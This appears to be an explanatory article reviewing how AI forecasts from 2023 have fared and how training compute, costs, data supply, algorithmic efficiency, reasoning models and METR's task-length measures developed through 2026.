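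Different inputs explain only part of the disagreement. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model produced a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75 percent. Many of them evidently doubted that even enough compute would produce such an economic upheaval. Katja Grace, who led the survey, similarly told Henshall that the technical arguments reflect different underlying beliefs about how much, and how fast, the world is likely to change.

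### How the forecasts have fared

The superforecasters were wrong about spending almost immediately. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million by 2023, according to Altman. They also underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. On the four about AI performance, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

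| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The same advance in language models lies behind all four results, so they are not independent. They are also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. This mildly supports Epoch's approach, although the formula did well partly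 because many of the quantities change slowly. The Bostrom question resolves in 2030.

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, then 27 years away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert on a newer panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The newer forecast is more optimistic, but its milestone is easier because substantial help counts.

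The newer panel also forecasts AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. With the 20 percent chance that it does not happen included, the probability reaches 50 percent in about 2057, ten years later than in the 2023 survey, even though the definition no longer includes physical work.

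This does not mean experts have become more sceptical, because the panel has different members and predicts its own future agreement. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute revised its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found an error involving one of them. Panelists who answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimates, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. The superforecasters' answers now imply a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2047, while superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave it a 21 percent chance by 2050.

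Dates from models have also moved, often because their makers revised the models. Epoch AI's median went from 2036 in Hadshar's test to 2033 in TIME, and Epoch AI now lists 2029, after raising its assumed growth rates for spending and algorithms in October 2023. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that the project's median date for the full automation of coding had shifted by three to five years since April 2025, and that its views had changed more because of revisions to the model than because of new evidence.

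## What has happened to computing power, cost, data and algorithms since 2023?

Training compute has kept up the pace Sevilla expected in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as a baseline but warned that new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs could change that rate.

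### Large training runs and small ones

A month later Anthropic released figures that fit the trend less well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, so fivefold annual growth from March 2023 would have led to a model trained with about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations three years later, more than 25 times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

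The two accounts are compatible, because Epoch tracks the largest models and Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that the wording does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models having used more. Still, the disclosure is a reason to treat Epoch's recent entries with caution. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Developers disclose less now than they did in 2020. If Epoch's overestimates have grown as disclosures shrank, its estimated growth rate is too high.

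TIME anticipated the policy problem in November 2024, when Booth pointed out that President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold above the largest models of the day, on the assumption that more capable models would be bigger. McCandlish now says a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead.

Chip sales have grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Besides training models, AI companies use these chips to run experiments and answer users' questions, and some of the chips go to companies that train no large models. In its study of who uses AI chips, Epoch guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end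 of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.

At 40 percent of their peak speed, those 16 million chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over four hours. Training runs can therefore grow faster than chip sales for some years by using a larger share of total computing power, but not indefinitely, because at present rates that share roughly doubles every year.

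### What a training run costs

The study behind Henshall's cost article, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which Henshall reported as a doubling every nine months. For each run, the researchers counted only the part of the chips' purchase price lost to depreciation during training, then added the cost of electricity. If a developer buys $1 billion worth of chips that lose 30 percent of their value in a year, and trains a model on them for three months, the run costs $75 million plus electricity by this method, even though the developer has spent $1 billion on chips.

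This makes one of Henshall's comparisons misleading. He wrote that AI executives' plans outstripped the historical trend, citing among other examples a $100 billion supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning. The study's figures each cover one training run, but a supercomputer serves many runs over several years.

His other example was Amodei's prediction that the models due later in 2024 would cost around $1 billion to develop. Anthropic later told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note about this on his blog. This shows that a leading model can cost far less than $1 billion, though it doesn't refute Amodei, because Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model and he was speaking of the industry.

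Epoch now estimates that the cost of the largest models is growing 3.5-fold a year, faster than in Cottier's study. This is consistent with its other estimates, in which compute grows fivefold a year and the compute chips deliver per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending must grow about 3.4-fold. Sevilla said budgets would eventually level off, but they have not yet done so.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated staff costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. They counted the names on the paper announcing each model, then multiplied by typical pay and by the time they thought the work had taken. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. Author lists are a rough guide because they count someone who helped for a week the same as someone who worked for a year. Cottier expected staff's share to shrink as compute bills rose.

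Epoch later found that most of developers' research spending goes on experiments and other development work, and only a small share on final training runs. Neither the $75 million in the example above nor Epoch's 3.5-fold trend therefore measures the full cost of competing. Cottier told Henshall that only very well-funded companies would be able to compete. That seems right for the frontier, but followers have stayed close in at least one field. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best openly available model was six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity skills.

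### Oil and scarce text

In 2022, Epoch projected that good text would run out by 2026, counting only text that had passed a strict quality filter. Its 2024 revision included ordinary web pages and allowed for using a text several times. Epoch then estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. If training sets grew 70 percent a year from GPT-4's 13 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in early 2029, in the middle of that range.

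Ferguson and Levin thought such dates were misleading because they expected supply to rise with price. Before 1973 oil was cheap, and producers pumped only what was easy to reach. When prices rose, they drilled deeper and learned to extract oil from shale, and predictions of "peak oil" repeatedly failed. Ferguson and Levin argued that AI companies had likewise used only the data that cost almost nothing. The companies could still buy paywalled and private records, digitize archives, and record new data, such as the hand movements of surgeons. Ferguson and Levin expected them to pay for this once AI products earned enough. OpenAI had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on licences.

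The analogy is weak in one respect, because private emails can't replace textbooks as training data the way refined shale oil can replace other oil. The essay says search engines can't reach 96 to 99.8 percent of online data, but that figure is little evidence of how much of that data would be useful, or legal to use. Higher data prices also wouldn't keep progress at its old speed, since the same budget would buy less data.

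The essay mentioned only briefly that AI could create its own training data, but this possibility now looks more important. Developers use existing models to write new text, train small models on the output of large ones (known as distillation), and train models on problems whose answers a program can check. None of these methods requires more human writing, although the last works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify.

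### How fast do algorithms improve?

TIME's nine-month doubling time came from image recognition. For language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. The team came from Epoch and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work.

They began by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, with the formula

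score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is the S-shaped function from Epoch's study of image recognition. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

The next step was to separate compute from methods:

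C = k × ln(compute) + b.

*b* stands for the quality of the methods. The researchers found an average *k* of 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's gain through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168).

The range around this estimate runs from 1 to 50, mainly because *k* depends on three families of models. With the LLaMA 2 family the answer is fourfold a year, and with LLaMA 3.1 it is twentyfold. Other researchers have reached quite different numbers by measuring other things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several of them, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by a research institute concerned with AI risk, adds the highest:

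| Measure of progress | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a given prediction error, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Price of a given score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Compute for a given ability across many tests (Ho and colleagues) | 6× | 1–50× |
| Compute used by the most efficient models, with later training stages included, 2023–2025 (MIRI) | – | 16–60× |
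| Improvements that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | – |

MIRI's estimate is high partly because it includes gains from catching up with earlier models. A small model trained on a large one's answers can match last year's leader using very little computing power, but someone had to build that leader first. The lowest figure comes from experiments described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The paper attributes almost all the gains it could explain to changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but might improve efficiency by a factor of four at 10²⁵.

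If we ignore this dependence on scale, the formula used by Ho and colleagues gives a rough split of the credit between compute and better methods. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to ability each year, and better methods add about 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 a year that leading models gained. Epoch had earlier credited scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade. Kaplan gives algorithms a larger share than either estimate, which is plausible for a company whose models stayed under 10²⁶ operations. Such a model used less than five times GPT-4's compute, while three years of sixfold annual gains from algorithms would make each operation about 200 times as effective.

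### The slowdown that TIME investigated

Booth's November 2024 article followed reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information that AI developers were disappointed with their larger models. Gary Marcus told him that the scaling laws no longer predicted what systems could do and that the field had "hit a wall", possibly because it had run out of new data.

Ege Erdil of Epoch agreed that good data was scarce in reasoning and mathematics. But he thought every tenfold increase in scale had required new innovations, so overall progress might not slow even if scaling alone fell short. Sevilla suspected that expectations had been too high. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he had the impression that they had expected a model that could write a PhD thesis. GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3, and only 19 months had passed since then. Another hundredfold increase in compute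 would take up to a million chips, more than any cluster then had.

Later evidence favours Erdil. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, so progress was apparently speeding up when Booth asked whether it had slowed. This result alone is weak evidence, because in simulations their method for detecting such changes raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time. However, the faster pace has lasted. On Epoch's capability index, which uses the same approach, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Marcus was therefore wrong that the field was stuck, although he was right that the older approach had become less rewarding than its supporters hoped.

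Results from 2026 also suggest that training on text had not stopped improving models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction error of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to the fourth, takes the negative logarithm of that probability, and averages the results over many words.

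Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's numbers. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose by 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it.

The newer line covers less than a year, and the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so better training on code could explain much of the change. OpenAI's chart also plots error against dates. Raschka would like to see error plotted against training compute, which would help show whether larger training runs or better methods were responsible.

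### Sources of progress missing from the 2023 charts

The reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Pretraining error doesn't reflect the resulting gains in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's post, reported that three successive Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

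Reasoning models also work through a problem at length before they answer. This uses compute when someone runs the model, so training totals don't include it. Sevilla told Booth that researchers already knew such gains were possible, and pointed to an Epoch report from July 2023. None of the charts TIME published the following month showed run-time compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

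It is unclear how long the boost from reinforcement learning will last. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggested that both companies got the same one-time increase at different times.

A competing explanation for Anthropic's gains is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration at the company to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration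 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in a TIME essay that much of AI's progress was becoming invisible to the public. People who use a chatbot for emails and recipes have little chance to notice that it has become better at advanced mathematics. Progress was also hard to see on familiar tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Errors in the questions make it hard to score much above 93 percent honestly, so the small gain is not good evidence of a plateau.

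Results on harder tests gave a different impression. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), published in TIME, reported that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2 to 25.2 percent in a month. OpenAI, which had commissioned the questions, announced the higher score. Even so, the article was a useful correction to talk a month earlier that AI progress was stalling.

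### Charts of task length

Since 2025 METR has measured AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which is easier to picture than a test score. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. This length doubled roughly every seven months until 2024 and about every four months after that. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR reported a length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, which was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. By November 2026 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities had also become harder to measure.

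Critics object that AI's performance on real work lags behind what these charts suggest. The longer tasks tend to demand more specialist knowledge, so the measure mixes duration with difficulty. Test tasks also come with clear instructions and clear criteria for success. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, made a related complaint in a post that Pillay quoted. He wrote that models could solve hard problems served "neatly on a platter" but struggled to carry out long sequences of work on their own.

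The success rate matters too. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing each 16-hour task would finish a project of five such tasks, each depending on the one before, about 3 percent of the time, unless someone caught its mistakes.
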